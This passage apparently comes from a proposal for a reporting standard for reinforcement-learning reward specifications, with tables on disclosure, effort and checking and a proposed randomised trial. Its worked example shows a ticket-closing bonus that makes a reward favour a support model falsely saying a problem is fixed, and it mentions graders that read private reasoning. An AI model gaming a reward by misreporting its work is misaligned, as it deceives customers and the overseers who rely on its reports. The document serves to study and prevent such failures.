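The code tests pass because the code does exactly what the company specified. The reward model is not at fault either, since it scores the honest answer higher. The rise in average reward means little because version 2 rewards something that version 1 did not. Readers therefore need the staff check to see that the service got worse.

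The reward log shows when the problem began:

| Version | Date | Change | Reason | Honest answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | 0.7 × preference score | First version | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 20 April | Add 0.2 if the ticket closes | Too many tickets stayed open | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 11 May | Pay the 0.2 only if the customer does not reopen the ticket within 14 days | Version 2 failed the preference-order check | 0.42 | 0.35 to 0.55 |

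The last two columns give the scores of the same two answers under each version. A reader can see from them that the order reversed on 20 April because of the closing bonus. To discover this from the formula for version 2 alone, a reader would have to think of this pair of answers and guess their preference scores. Any bonus above 0.7 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.07 would have reversed the order, and the company's bonus of 0.2 was nearly three times that threshold.

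The log also lets a reader question the repair. Let q be the share of misled customers who never reopen their tickets. Under version 3, a false "fixed" earns 0.35 + 0.2q on average. If q is above 0.35, this exceeds 0.42 and version 3 still rewards lying. The company could estimate q from old tickets before training.

### Public, confidential and optional items

Companies should publish the intended outcome, shaping reward, both measures and preference-order results in full. These show what training favours without giving competitors much to copy. Some material in the other items should go only to a regulator.

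| Item | Public | Regulator only |
|---|---|---|
| Task specification | Everything except the contents of commercial training environments | Those environments |
| Dated entry | A cryptographic commitment, if the text is secret | The text |
| Reward log | Dates, changes, reasons and the scores of the test pairs | Details of dropped rewards that are trade secrets |
| Known exploits | The types found, how common they were and how the developer searched | Instructions for exploits that still work |
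| Signals and weights | The signals, their ranges and weights, the drift penalty and the stopping rule | Methods for detecting fake votes |
| Rater and grader instructions | Instructions to raters, and the version and inputs of each grader | Prompts of graders still in use, and the full set of comparisons |
| Code tests | Methods and results | The code and training logs |

Casper and colleagues want developers who collect examples from a public app to explain how they guard against deliberately corrupted data. The public part of the report could confirm that such safeguards exist and give test results, while the regulator receives the details.

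A company could still hide an embarrassing weight by calling it a trade secret. Anthropic partly addresses this problem in its risk reports by giving the redacted text to an internal team and some external reviewers, and asking them to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. A specification report should mark each omission, give a reason, and include the reviewers' comments. The regulator should choose the external reviewers.

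Reports can omit results for other discount factors, the reasons for choosing an algorithm, and the experiments used to choose each weight. Reports on small simulation studies can also omit the dated entry and the known exploits.

### How much work, and who checks it

A report's requirements should depend on who could be harmed and how likely others are to reuse the reward. A student who trains an agent in a toy world should not have to fill in the same report as a company with millions of users. The times below are rough guesses.

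| Project | Required | Authors' time | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation study with no planned use | Intended outcome, task specification, shaping reward, reward log, two measures, preference-order check | 3 to 6 hours | A technical reviewer, for 1 to 2 hours |
| Research with robots or patients, or a reward that others will reuse | All items that apply | 2 to 5 days | A specialist with access to the code, for about a day |
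| Widely used product | All items that apply, plus a confidential file | 3 to 6 weeks at first, then about 2 days per major update | An inspector from outside the company, for several weeks a year |

The shortest time estimate is based on medical journals, where the dedicated check at *BMJ Open* took 87 minutes per manuscript and COMPare needed one to seven hours per trial. For companies, most of the initial work would be building automatic code tests. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* estimates that a fairly reliable process for one such test, on access to reasoning, would take a couple of person-weeks. Updates would then add little work. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, so at two days each, reporting them would have taken about ten working days. Logging small internal experiments by hand would take longer, but when a language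 model writes the candidate rewards as code, as in Eureka, a program can save each version automatically.

At a conference, the checker should be a reviewer with no other task, because general reminders to ordinary reviewers achieved little in the medical trials. The checker would recalculate a few returns, compare the printed reward with the code and send the authors specific requests before acceptance. A language model could make an initial comparison of the reward and the code, and the reviewer would then confirm any discrepancies it flags and check a sample of what it passes.

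In a company, someone outside the team that designed the reward should do the checks before the main run and have the authority to delay it. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training environments and that nobody was responsible for making sure that none of the rewards depended on the model's reasoning. Whether or not that is true, the report should name one person responsible for the whole specification. An outside inspector would then repeat a sample of the checks.

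### A trial of the standard

According to Hopewell and colleagues, CONSORT 2025's developers reviewed the literature, surveyed more than 300 people on possible changes and discussed the results with 30 experts at a two-day meeting. An RL standard would need similar consultation, which would probably change several of the items proposed here. The standard also needs a randomised trial, because experts can agree on a checklist that has no effect.

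The grid world that Booth and colleagues used would suit the first part because nobody has to judge whether a participant's reward is good. A program can calculate the best policy for that reward and test whether that policy does the task in all 12 layouts of food and water.

The trial would randomly assign people with RL training to one of three groups:

- The first designs a reward in the usual way.
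- The second also completes a specification report.
- The third completes the report, and a trained checker responds with specific requests before the final training run.

Everyone would have 90 minutes, including time for the report and any revisions, so that extra time could not explain a better result. The researchers would preregister the primary outcome, the share of final rewards that fail in at least one layout, and the main comparison, the third group against the first. They would need about 93 people per group, or 279 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 53%, the rate in the original study, to 33% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Paying each participant $40, as Booth and colleagues did, would cost about $11,200, plus the checkers' wages.

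Each participant should work under only one condition. Muslimani and colleagues had each participant work under every condition, which requires fewer people, but here someone who has written a specification report may remember its questions when designing the next reward without one. The researchers should also count the sound rewards that participants made worse after a mistaken request, since the novice checkers in the medical study raised many false alarms.

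A second part would test the items for RLHF. Researchers would prepare 30 small training projects for language models, 10 sound and 20 with one planted fault each. The faults might include a reversed sign, a grader that reads private reasoning, or a bonus like the one for closing tickets. Checkers would receive an ordinary methods section, a specification report, or the report and the code, and all would have the same time to find faults. If the report helps, its readers should find more of the bad bonuses than readers of the methods section. They should miss most of the code errors unless they also have the code or the report includes honest results from the code tests. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so researchers could use the trial to compare the three kinds of disclosure but not to predict how many faults checkers would catch in a company's real training runs.
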